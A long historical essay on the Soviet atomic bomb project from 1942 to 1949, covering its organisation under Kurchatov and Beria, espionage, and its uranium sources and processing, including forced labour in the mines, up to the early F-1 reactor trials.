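# The Soviet atomic bomb project under Kurchatov and Beria: what set its pace, 1942 to 1949

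## From a small laboratory to a state priority, 1942 to 1946

The Soviet atomic bomb project began as a small research effort in September 1942 and became the country's top priority in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Its first weapon, a plutonium bomb called RDS-1, exploded on 29 August 1949 on the steppe near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science, and Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's longtime security chief, ran the administration. They had to create a uranium industry, reactors, a plutonium works and a weapons laboratory in a country that had just lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. The bomb came sooner than American analysts expected but later than Kurchatov had promised, and both differences need explaining.

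### Fission, graphite and plutonium

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. The reaction sustains itself if at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. Physicists describe this with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. A reactor is critical when k is 1.

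A chain reaction is hard to sustain in natural uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Slowing the neutrons down helps because a slow neutron is about 250 times more likely to enter a given uranium-235 nucleus than a given uranium-238 nucleus, which more than offsets uranium-238's 140-to-1 majority. Engineers therefore surround lumps of uranium with a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons that bounce off them without absorbing too many. Graphite, a form of carbon, works as a moderator, as does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium.

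Even so, the margin is thin. For a very large reactor, k is the product of four numbers, η × ε × p × f. The first, η, is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron the uranium absorbs, about 1.33. Fissions by fast neutrons raise the total by a factor ε, about 1.03. A fraction p of the neutrons, say 0.89, slow down without being absorbed by uranium-238, and a fraction f of those, say 0.88, are absorbed in uranium rather than in the graphite or other materials. The product is about 1.07. If impurities lower f to 0.82, k falls to 1 even before leakage is counted, and no real reactor will start. Boron is a notorious impurity because one boron atom per million carbon atoms raises the graphite's absorption by about a fifth.

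Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, which makes a reactor hard to start but also produces plutonium, the reason to build one. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays within hours into neptunium and over the following days into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the irradiated uranium and extract the plutonium. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 instead takes an enormous plant, because the two isotopes differ in weight by little more than one per cent. Plutonium production is slow, at roughly a gram for each megawatt of heat that the reactor sustains for a day. In the bomb, conventional explosives compress the plutonium until an uncontrolled chain reaction begins.

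### Laboratory No. 2

Soviet physicists had got much of the way to this on their own. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) recount in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1940, and that two of Kurchatov's students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all such work. The institutes moved east, and Kurchatov went to Sevastopol to protect warships against magnetic mines.

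Flerov noticed that British, American and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and concluded that those countries were working on a bomb. He wrote to leading physicists, to the Academy of Sciences and to officials, and in mid-1942 to Stalin. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, judges that the letter to Stalin did not decide the matter but added to many intelligence reports that supported the same conclusion. On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed an order of the State Defense Committee, his small war cabinet, telling the Academy to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

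A second order, dated 11 February 1943, made Kurchatov scientific leader. He was 40 and little known. Shamberg relates that Abram Ioffe, head of the Leningrad institute where Kurchatov had built up nuclear physics, declined the post because of his age and recommended Kurchatov. Vyacheslav Molotov, who supervised the work for the government, remembered choosing Kurchatov himself after the physicist Peter Kapitsa told him that the bomb was a matter for the future. The Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow on 12 April 1943. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov began with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, 6 tons of steel, two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments and 500 square metres of floor space.

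Kurchatov spread these limited resources over many lines of work. His own group worked on the graphite reactor, Abram Alikhanov on the heavy-water reactor, Isaak Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich on isotope separation, and Kurchatov's brother Boris on the chemistry of plutonium. By the end of April 1944 the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, according to Shamberg. Kovalchuk and colleagues give a figure of 100 for 1944, including support workers.

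On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov bypassed his immediate superiors and wrote to Beria. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he said that an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering power had formed abroad, and that the Soviet position was "completely unsatisfactory". According to the fuller text in Kovalchuk and colleagues, raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, and Laboratory No. 2 lacked technical resources. Other organisations were making no progress because nobody directed them all and they did not understand how important the problem was, two complaints that concern authority more than physics.

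Beria took over supervision on 3 December 1944. Lev Ryabev, a later Soviet nuclear minister, called that month the turning point in the project's fate, but the project does not seem to have grown much right away. The historian David Holloway estimated that about a thousand people or fewer were working on the whole project in early 1945 (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). In May of that year, Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people at the laboratory, including support staff.

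### What intelligence supplied

The first important document, the report of Britain's MAUD committee, reached Moscow in October 1941. The British government had asked this group of physicists whether a uranium bomb was feasible, and they had concluded that it was. Historians still disagree about which spy supplied the report. Holloway names John Cairncross, while Shamberg credits Donald Maclean with the first report from London. Nobody in Moscow acted on the MAUD report. German armies were approaching the city, and Beria suspected that his British sources were too good to be true.

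Kurchatov saw the material only in the autumn of 1942. On 27 November he sent Molotov an assessment. By Holloway's summary, he judged that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had written the British report. Details about plutonium followed in the first half of 1943. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, report from a conference of Soviet veterans that plutonium became the preferred route soon afterwards. By September 1944 Kurchatov was working through 3,000 new pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, then supplied the finding that plutonium made in a reactor is prone to spontaneous fission, which is a problem for any bomb designer. He also supplied a rather detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists could not have produced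 either at the time.

Kurchatov could not send this intelligence straight to a Soviet design office, because a spy's document might be wrong or planted, and he could not tell most of his staff that it existed. He passed some of it to Khariton and turned much of the rest into instructions and questions for people who did not know where they came from. Many supposed that another group was working on the same problem. Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition, but Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that his insights often came from the intelligence files. The laboratory could also check findings with its own experiments. Its cyclotron, a particle accelerator, started up on 25 September 1944 and made traces of plutonium by irradiating uranium with neutrons, enough for Boris Kurchatov to begin measuring the element's properties.

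Espionage could not supply everything the project needed. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the veterans' conference that it saved time but that Soviet scientists solved the scientific problems. His statement carries some weight because he had a professional interest in claiming more. Reed and Kramish add that the American plants' practical know-how in fuel reprocessing, metallurgy and fabrication was virtually impossible to steal.

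### Who could give orders to whom

After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project the unified leadership that Kurchatov had been asking for. In his assessment of November 1942, Kurchatov had proposed a special committee chaired by Molotov, with three academicians among its members. On 20 August 1945 the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a special committee by edict, but with Beria as chair. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, were physicists. The others included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the party apparatus, Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, and several industrial and police managers.

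The edict also set up two bodies under this Special Committee. A Technical Council, made up mostly of scientists, including Ioffe, Khariton and Alikhanov, examined research plans and designs before the committee saw them. The First Chief Directorate managed the laboratories, mines and factories. Its head was Boris Vannikov, whom Stalin released from his post as commissar for munitions. Vannikov's first deputy was Avraami Zavenyagin, deputy head of the NKVD, the interior commissariat that ran the labour camps.

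Several provisions of the edict explain why the new bodies could move quickly in an economy where every factory already had a plan to fulfil:

- The Special Committee could issue directives that other commissariats had to carry out. When a matter needed a government decision, it took the draft directly to Stalin.
- The committee itself fixed the money, workforce and materials that the First Chief Directorate required. Gosplan, the state planning agency, then entered them under "special expenditures", and Voznesensky, as head of Gosplan and a member of the committee, stood on both sides of that transaction.
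- No outside institution could interfere with the First Chief Directorate, or even ask for information about its work, without special permission.
- Beria controlled all intelligence gathering on uranium and atomic bombs, whichever service did it.

Stalin dissolved the State Defense Committee in September 1945, and the Special Committee came under the ordinary government, which was called the Council of Ministers from March 1946. According to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, the Special Committee was in practice an independent body answerable only to Stalin. It met more than 140 times in just under eight years.

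A decree of June 1946 on the weapon bureau shows how the project was run. Kurchatov, Khariton, Vannikov and two colleagues wrote the proposals, and Stalin approved them as chairman of the Council of Ministers. The decree assigned tasks by name and date to institutes under the ministers of armaments, transport machine building and agricultural machine building, and required each minister to report every month to the Special Committee. Vannikov had himself become minister of agricultural machine building in March 1946, taking over most of the old munitions plants, so he had helped draft some of the orders he then had to carry out.

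Kurchatov decided what the project needed and in what order, and Beria obtained it. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, quoted by Kovalchuk and colleagues, reads the committee's minutes that way and concludes that no government had ever given scientists so much power. Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that grew out of Laboratory No. 2, and their account is more favorable than the evidence supports. Beria kept a personal representative in every nuclear plant. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of them told Khariton that he received many letters denouncing Khariton and believed none of them. Khariton was a Jew who had earned his doctorate in Cambridge, his father had gone into exile under Lenin, and his mother lived in Jerusalem, so he had reason to take the remark seriously. He and a colleague later described Beria as both the personification of evil in modern Russian history and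 a first-class manager. Shamberg considers fear a significant part of how Beria managed.

The best figure for the project's size comes from official data for 1951, cited by Holloway, which put the workforce at more than 600,000. About half of these people were prospecting for uranium or mining it. About 200,000 mined it in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 people worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium centre. Because the data are from two years after the first test, they probably overstate the workforce of 1949.

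The total cost is much harder to establish, partly because the edict of 1945 combined the spending into one opaque budget line. Only partial figures are on record. The government allotted Laboratory No. 2 four million rubles for 1944. In 1946 the first buildings of the weapon bureau alone had a budget of 30 million, and the builders could start without approved plans or estimates and bill for whatever they spent.

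### Kapitsa's objections and Stalin's answer

Kapitsa, the most famous physicist on the Special Committee, served for four months. He had spent thirteen years in Cambridge with Ernest Rutherford, the founder of nuclear physics, and during the war had run a government department that made oxygen by a process he had invented. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin that it was time for men of Beria's type to learn respect for scientists, and asked to leave. Stalin did not reply, and Kapitsa wrote again, at length, on 25 November.

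This second letter made two complaints. The first concerned Beria, whom Kapitsa credited with energy and a quick grasp of essentials, but a conductor, he wrote, "ought not only to wave the baton, but also to understand the score". Soviet physicists came to know this passage by rumour. The translation is Holloway's, from The New York Review of Books in 1990, when the letters had just appeared in Moscow. Kapitsa wanted scientists to be in a position to stop an official from making a scientifically wrong decision.

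He also objected to the project's strategy. He argued that instead of following the American path, it should look for a cheaper and quicker one suited to Soviet means, and that it should pursue a single direction rather than Kurchatov's many parallel lines. He did not object to a Soviet bomb as such, although Beria spread the story that he refused to work on one and some Western admirers later believed it.

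Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) describes an hour-long meeting with Stalin, Molotov and Beria in the Kremlin on the evening of 25 January. Stalin's remarks there read like a reply to the letter. He told Kurchatov that small-scale work was a waste of effort and that he should proceed broadly, "on a Russian scale", with every assistance and without looking for the cheapest paths. The state had suffered greatly, he said, but it could still let several thousand people live "better than very well", with dachas and cars. He also wanted the fullest use of German people, equipment and factories. According to the notes, talk then turned to Kapitsa and three other senior physicists, with misgivings about whom they were working for. In an obscure phrase in the English translation,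 Stalin adds that the work need not be quick, which is hard to reconcile with the deadlines he approved five months later.

Kapitsa objected to copying the American bomb, but Khariton told Holloway why the project did so: "We were under pressure to do it quickly." The American plutonium design had worked twice, in the New Mexico desert and over Nagasaki, and Kurchatov had a description of it. Kapitsa wanted to search for another approach, with no guarantee of what they would find. Copying also narrowed the possible causes of a failure, and the physicists could have been imprisoned or worse if the bomb failed. Soviet designers tested an improved plutonium bomb of their own in September 1951, so the talent that Kapitsa wanted to trust did exist. But by then they had working plutonium plants and one successful test, neither of which they had in 1945.

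Although the design of RDS-1 was copied, Goncharov and colleagues, working from the committee's archive, insist that the designers put it through a full cycle of experiments, theory and design studies before anyone tested it. The reactor was not borrowed from abroad. Kurchatov preferred graphite to heavy water because a comparison of Soviet industrial capacities indicated that graphite reactors could deliver plutonium in quantity a year sooner. Alikhanov argued hard for heavy water and lost, but in December 1945 he received his own laboratory to pursue it.

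In August 1946, after a commission had condemned the oxygen process, Stalin signed Kapitsa's dismissal from his institute as well. Stalin had already refused to let Beria arrest Kapitsa.

### KB-11 and the first deadlines

By then the bomb had its own design bureau. In April the *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946) had turned one sector of Laboratory No. 2 into KB-11, with Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister, as its head and Khariton as chief designer. The bureau's site was Plant No. 550, a munitions works at Sarov, which disappeared from published Soviet maps that year.

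The USSR Council of Ministers followed with detailed orders on 21 June, in *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946). They show how highly the state ranked the project while the country was still on ration cards. The interior ministry was to take up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve and finish the first buildings by 1 October. Scientists at the site would get three meals a day and up to double pay, along with a library of up to 5,000 technical books, aircraft, a private railway carriage and 1,200 metres of carpet.

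For secrecy, the text calls the bomb a "jet engine", abbreviated RDS, and specifies two versions. S-1, with "heavy fuel", was a plutonium bomb modelled on the American device of July 1945. S-2, with "light fuel", was a uranium-235 bomb modelled on the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Goncharov and colleagues confirm this identification. S-1 became RDS-1. The uranium version was never tested, and the name RDS-2 went to the improved plutonium bomb of 1951.

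| Task for KB-11 | S-1 (plutonium) | S-2 (uranium-235) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | 1 July 1946 | 1 July 1946 |
| Design of the main units | 1 July 1947 | 1 July 1947 |
| Five prototypes without nuclear material | 1 September 1947 | 1 September 1947 |
| State test on the ground | 1 January 1948 | 1 June 1948 |
| State test from the air | 1 March 1948 | 1 January 1949 |

Khariton had ten days to prepare the specification, and most of his laboratories were to open between September 1946 and June 1947, while design work was already under way. These deadlines applied to the design and assembly of the weapon, but its plutonium had to come from a reactor. In June 1946 the Soviet Union did not yet have a working reactor, or enough uranium on hand to fill a large one.

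## Where the uranium came from, 1943 to 1950

Kurchatov asked for about 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one to make plutonium, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. In May 1945 Laboratory No. 2 had seven tonnes of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000). Uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so this supply contained about six tonnes of uranium, or 3 per cent of what Kurchatov wanted.

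Tonnages of uranium are easy to misread because the material loses most of its weight between the mine and the reactor. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, uses published Soviet documents to put average Central Asian ore at 0.07 per cent uranium in December 1946. Soviet mills processed ore into a concentrate of about 40 per cent uranium, which chemists purified into oxide and metallurgists reduced to metal. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that the NKVD had 430 tonnes of ore available in the spring of 1945. At the Central Asian grade, that ore would have contained about 300 kilograms of uranium.

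In 1943 the Soviet Union bought a little uranium from the United States under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. It received 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, allowed the sale because a refusal might have revealed the project. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

### The captured German stock

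On 23 March 1945, at a meeting in Stalin's office, Beria proposed sending teams into Germany to look for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Zavenyagin took charge, and his main group, which included Khariton, Kikoin and Artsimovich, reached Berlin on 3 May. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in all. Since Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff, Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months.

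One team went to Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer company had made uranium metal for the German project. American aircraft had bombed the plant heavily, but the team still found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide, along with specifications and descriptions of the process.

Khariton and Kikoin did not know about this find when they began their own search. A bookkeeper at a former paint factory in the Grunau district of Berlin directed Kikoin to a building where the firm had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not where it had gone. In Potsdam the two physicists learned who managed Rohes's Belgian office, and Kikoin had him arrested. The manager admitted that the uranium existed but would not say where it was. Kikoin handed him over to SMERSH, the military counterintelligence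 service, and by the next morning its interrogators had the name of a town, Neustadt.

Germany had about twenty towns named Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Soviet physicists looking for uranium visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they saw only barrels of lead for treating hides in a tannery warehouse. The chief engineer mentioned that another firm had left goods in the barrels alongside, which turned out to hold more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. The material had come from the Belgian Congo, as Ichikawa notes, and Germany had acquired it after occupying Belgium.

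In 1946 Kurchatov wrote that the search had brought back 300 tonnes of "uranium oxide and other uranium compounds". Oleynikov finds this consistent with the two big discoveries, although the amounts he gives for them total little more than 200 tonnes. Smaller stocks may account for the rest. The 300 tonnes is the weight of the compounds, so the uranium in them weighed less.

### Jáchymov and the secret treaty

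The captured stock could not be replenished, so the project needed mines. The best known in Europe was Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side of the Ore Mountains, which had supplied the residues in which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium. About sixty Soviet soldiers occupied it in 1945 without the Czechoslovak government's knowledge. Secret treaty talks, code-named "Chalupa" (cottage), began in August.

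Hakl (2021), in *Vznik a vývoj uranového průmyslu v Československu v letech 1945-1960*, describes the negotiations in detail. Zdeněk Fierlinger, the pro-Soviet Czechoslovak prime minister, offered half the ore in return for technical help. The Soviet negotiator, Ivan Bakulin, wanted all of it and a joint company with exclusive prospecting rights across the country. Fierlinger's government was about to nationalise much of the country's industry, including foreign holdings, and refused to create a new foreign-owned company. Molotov conceded this in early November. The Soviet side got nearly everything else it wanted, and the two governments signed the agreement on 23 November 1945.

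The treaty ran for twenty years. A Czechoslovak state enterprise would mine the ore, under a commission of two Czechoslovak and two Soviet members who had to agree on plans and prices. Soviet specialists would serve as technical director, chief engineer and head of technical control. Czechoslovakia could keep no more than 10 per cent of the ore and concentrate for the first five years, and the rest would go to the Soviet Union at production cost plus a "normal" profit. The Soviet Union would return half of any radium extracted from its share. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the main terms resembled those of the 1944 agreement between Britain, the United States and Belgium for uranium from the Congo. That agreement was also long-term and secured the whole supply for its buyers.

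The Soviet members of the commission soon refused to leave Czechoslovakia even the 10 per cent, and they excluded the cost of miners' housing from the price. Fierlinger had hoped for Soviet support in a border dispute with Poland but never received it. Parliament did not vote on the treaty, and the cabinet had approved a shorter protocol than the one its minister signed. In January 1946 the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped no Czechoslovak uranium would ever be used for mass destruction, but his government disowned the speech.

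The enterprise also needed miners while the country was expelling most of its German inhabitants. German prisoners of war filled many of the jobs, and Zeman counts 3,563 of them among 7,966 employees in 1948. The Czech study *Těžba uranu versus „očista” pohraničí* adds that between 1946 and 1948 the authorities forced several thousand ethnic Germans to work there, although this conflicted with the policy of removing them from the border region.

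The prisoners of war left in 1949, and the government replaced them with convicts. The justice ministry promised 5,500 that year. When a deputy minister objected that the courts could not convict so many people in time, the minister, Alexej Čepička, summoned the presiding judges of the State Court. He told them on 22 June that they would be held responsible for any case still open on 30 June. René (2018) gives a total of 65,000 prisoners in the Jáchymov camps by 1961 in *History of Uranium Mining in Central Europe*.

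### Wismut

Much richer deposits lay on the German side of the same mountains, in Saxony, but nobody knew this in August 1945. A Soviet-led search began there in September, and miners produced the first ore at Johanngeorgenstadt and Oberschlema in April 1946. In May 1947 the Soviet Union took over the mining firms as reparations, and in July it registered them as a Soviet joint-stock company under the cover name Wismut, German for bismuth. The company's successor, also called Wismut, gives an output of 17.2 tonnes of uranium for 1946. According to Hakl, deliveries then rose to 150 tonnes in 1947, 321 in 1948 and 768 in 1949.

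Saxony had more uranium than Jáchymov, and because it was under Soviet military occupation, the Soviet Union did not have to bargain over a share or a price. A later Soviet estimate put East German reserves at 1,600 tonnes and Czechoslovak reserves at 465, although both figures proved far too low. Saxon ore was also about twice as rich as Central Asian ore, at 0.15 per cent uranium in 1948.

The growth depended on a huge workforce, much of it forced labour. Medvedev writes that German prisoners of war and interned ethnic Germans did most of the work in Czechoslovakia and Saxony, and that the prisoners of war alone numbered nearly 50,000 in 1948. Fewer than 4,000 of them were at Jáchymov, so if his figure is right, almost all the others must have been in Saxony. Prisoners of war cannot explain the peak of about 200,000 workers in 1950 and 1951, because the Soviet Union was sending them home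 by then.

Angelina Guskova, a Soviet physician who specialised in radiation sickness, visited the company in 1957. Ichikawa summarises her account of narrow tunnels, poor ventilation, frequent fires and temperatures of up to 70°C. Miners breathed rock dust and radon, a radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off. Four-fifths of the cases of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, had begun between 1949 and 1951, when managers sacrificed working conditions to raise output. Mining also destroyed the spa and centre of Oberschlema.

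### Combine No. 6

The Soviet Union's known uranium deposits lay mostly around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where geologists had earlier looked for radium. In November 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered mining to begin at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Medvedev says a converted factory there was producing four tonnes of concentrate a year by May 1943, but also that the country still had no uranium two years after the order. These statements can hardly both be true, and even the reported rate would have supplied at most 1.6 tonnes of uranium a year.

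Transport was one reason for the failure. Some deposits were up to 450 kilometres from the mill, and donkeys carried the ore over mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Medvedev estimated that a tonne of concentrate required about 2,000 tonnes of ore, or at least 20,000 donkey loads. A shortage of workers was another reason. The whole Soviet uranium industry employed only 500 people at the end of 1944, because few would volunteer to live in a wilderness without housing.

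On 8 December 1944 Stalin transferred uranium mining to the NKVD, which could force people to work there. The mines and mills became Combine No. 6 on 15 May 1945, under an NKVD colonel. The combine had 2,295 prisoners by August, whom the NKVD had picked from many camps for their experience in mining, chemistry or engineering. The NKVD also sent Moldavians and Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from Crimea in 1944. The Moldavians had the right to go home from 1948, but the authorities kept them there in case they talked about the mines. In 1950 the authorities compromised by moving them away from the most dangerous work. That year the combine had 18,000 workers, 7,210 of them prisoners.

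Conditions were harsher still in the camps of Kolyma, in the far north-east, where prisoners began to build uranium mines in 1947. An amnesty in 1948 freed 2,292 prisoners who had built the weapon bureau at Sarov and knew where it was. That December the interior ministry ordered 2,000 of them to a special camp in the Kolyma system, which mined gold, coal, nickel and cobalt as well as uranium.

The First Chief Directorate treated Combine No. 6 as its most urgent construction job. In the first quarter of 1946 the combine received 12 million rubles, more than any other plant, and a year later it employed nearly a quarter of the directorate's staff. Mellor observes that neither money nor coercion could improve the quality of the ore.

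### How much each source supplied

The table gives output in tonnes of contained uranium and excludes the captured stock. Hakl's *Export of the Czechoslovak Uranium Ore to the Soviet Union in 1946-1959* gives the Czechoslovak figures, some of them taken from Jančík (2007), and the German figures from 1947. The other figures come from Wismut, Medvedev and Ichikawa. Entries marked "est." are calculated from amounts of ore or concentrate.

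| Year | Czechoslovakia | Saxony | Combine No. 6 | Total from all mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | not under Soviet control | not under Soviet control | no reliable figure | no figure |
| 1945 | 30.8, nearly all from dumps and old stocks | none | 3 (est.) | no figure |
| 1946 | 18.0 (Ichikawa: 14.5) | 17.2 | 7 | 100.8, including 62 from abroad |
| 1947 | 60.1 | 150 | almost 25 (perhaps 66) | no figure |
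| 1948 | 102.7 | 321 | 50 (est.; perhaps 130) | no figure |
| 1949 | 92.9 from mines alone (conflicting figure: 281.3) | 768 | no figure | no figure |
| 1950 | 281.3 | no figure; probably over 1,000 | 200 (est.) | 2,080.7 (Guskova: 1,850) |

The table's 281.3 tonnes for Czechoslovakia in 1949 look like an error, because Hakl's table repeats the number for 1950 and his text assigns it to that year. The foreign columns for 1946 add up to only 35 tonnes, but the reported foreign total is 62. The Czechoslovak stocks of 1945 would account for most of the difference if they reached the Soviet Union in 1946, and Bulgaria also supplied some uranium. The domestic total for 1946 is 38.8 tonnes, far more than Combine No. 6 produced. Ichikawa attributes another 13.4 tonnes to mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, but at the reported grade their ore would have contained only half that much uranium.

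The total for 1950, which Ichikawa describes as uranium ore, must be contained uranium, because Combine No. 6 alone processed more than 600,000 tonnes of ore that year. The total must also include uranium from Eastern Europe, because the combine's Central Asian ore held at most about 400 tonnes of uranium. Subtracting Soviet and Czechoslovak output leaves well over 1,000 tonnes, and Wismut is the only source large enough to have supplied most of it.

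Domestic ore yielded little uranium. According to Medvedev, the combine's mills processed 176,000 tonnes of ore in 1947 into 66 tonnes of concentrate, enough for almost 25 tonnes of metal. Each tonne of metal therefore required about 7,000 tonnes of ore. Reactor A, the first production reactor, needed 150 tonnes of metal. At the 1947 rate, one load would have taken more than a million tonnes of ore and about six years to produce.

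These figures may be too pessimistic. At 0.07 per cent, 176,000 tonnes of ore contain about 123 tonnes of uranium. Soviet mills recovered 56 per cent on average, which would give 69 tonnes, close to the 66 that Medvedev calls concentrate. He may have mistaken the weight of the uranium in the concentrate for the weight of the concentrate itself. Ichikawa's figures for 1946, 7 tonnes of metal from 18,000 tonnes of ore, support this reading. They give about 2,600 tonnes of ore per tonne of metal, which matches the grade and recovery rate, although Medvedev gives 35,000 tonnes of ore for that year. Even if the 66 tonnes were all uranium, the combine's whole output to the end of 1947 would have filled only about half of reactor A.

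Oleynikov concludes that the captured uranium was enough for the first loads of both F-1, the experimental reactor, and reactor A. It could have been, but the weight of the stock alone does not prove it. The two reactors took 196 tonnes of uranium, 46 of them in F-1. If the 300 tonnes from Germany had all been good oxide, they would have contained about 255 tonnes of uranium, and the plant would have had to turn 77 per cent of it into usable fuel. That is plausible but leaves little room for waste, rejected metal or other experiments. If the mixture averaged only 65 per cent uranium, it would have held 195 tonnes, just short of the amount needed even if none was lost in processing.

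The reactors used newly mined uranium as well as captured stocks. By the end of 1946, mines in the Soviet Union had supplied less than half of what F-1 needed, so the German stock mattered most for that reactor. By the time workers loaded reactor A in 1948, the mines in the table had produced about 300 more tonnes, over half of it in Saxony. Medvedev says that most of reactor A's uranium came from captured stocks and from the Czechoslovak and German mines, but he does not say how much came from each.

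### From oxide to metal at Elektrostal

Like the graphite, the uranium metal had to be very pure, because some impurities absorb neutrons. Soviet chemists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal in late 1944, but they had no factory process. To develop one, the project turned to Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, who had grown up in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. In mid-May 1945 Artsimovich and Flerov found him in a village west of Berlin and asked him to come to the city for a few days, but the Soviets held him for the next ten years.

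Riehl and his colleagues set up their equipment at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, a former munitions works near Moscow. The first machinery came from Auer, whose plants Soviet crews had stripped of everything they could move. When a vacuum furnace went missing, Zavenyagin traced it by telephone to Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and had it flown back within two days. The German group had 14 specialists, in a plant that eventually employed 4,500 people.

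They began with Auer's wartime process and changed it in three ways:

- **Purification.** Auer had purified uranium by crystallising it over and over, which was slow. Riehl read in the Russian translation of the Smyth report, the official American account of the bomb project, that the Americans used ether. Uranium nitrate dissolves in ether while most impurities stay behind in water. Two of his colleagues, Günther Wirths and Herbert Thieme, had a production version ready by June 1946.
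- **Reduction to metal.** At first the plant heated uranium oxide with calcium, which takes up the oxygen (UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO). The calcium oxide does not melt, and the metal forms as grains scattered through it. A Soviet scientist suggested using uranium tetrafluoride (UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂). Calcium fluoride does melt, so the heavier uranium sinks and collects in one piece. The plant adopted this as its main method in 1947.
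- **Melting and casting.** A Soviet induction furnace, which heats metal with a rapidly changing magnetic field, soon replaced the vacuum furnace from Germany.

Riehl believed that the idea of using tetrafluoride came from espionage. Other accounts trace it to experiments at a Moscow institute in 1944. If those accounts are right, the main process of 1947 was Soviet in origin, and Wirths and the plant's chief engineer together adapted it for the factory. The ether process owed more to Riehl's group, who worked it out from a published hint and ordered the equipment from a ceramics factory in Thuringia. The calcium also came from Germany at first.

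Most of the other German specialists had little to do with the first bomb. Manfred von Ardenne, Gustav Hertz and Max Steenbeck worked near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, mainly on separating uranium-235, which a plutonium bomb did not need. Max Volmer designed a heavy-water plant after the project had chosen graphite. Heinz Pose's laboratory at Obninsk studied reactors with beryllium as the moderator. Two of Pose's scientists, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, stopped work in 1948, after their two-year contracts had run out and a fence had gone up around the site. The authorities imprisoned both for sabotage, and Riewe received 25 years in the camps.

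## From the F-1 reactor to the first test, 1946 to 1949

Kurchatov built F-1, the first reactor to use the new metal, in the grounds of Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. It tested whether uranium and graphite from Soviet factories would sustain a chain reaction. Emelyanov's *Notes on the History of the First Atomic Reactor in the USSR* quotes a report by the physicist V. S. Fursov that even after much research there was "no absolute certainty of the final success". Kurchatov had known since 1943 that an American graphite reactor worked, so the doubt was mainly about the materials.

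Ordinary laboratory glass and enamel contain boron, so chemists who purified uranium in such vessels contaminated it again. Emelyanov explains that they had to develop new vessels. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Sarov weapon laboratory, reports in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* that the specification for graphite allowed five parts of boron per million and that the factory achieved 1.2 to 1.7. If those figures are right, the factory had to make purer graphite than the specification required, because five parts per million would roughly double the graphite's absorption of neutrons.

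Kurchatov's group began in the summer of 1946 in a large army tent, where they looked for the best size of uranium block. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, they built and dismantled four trial piles between August and November, each larger than the last. A pile too small to be critical still multiplies the neutrons from a source, and physicists can use the amount of multiplication to judge how good the materials are and how large the finished reactor must be.

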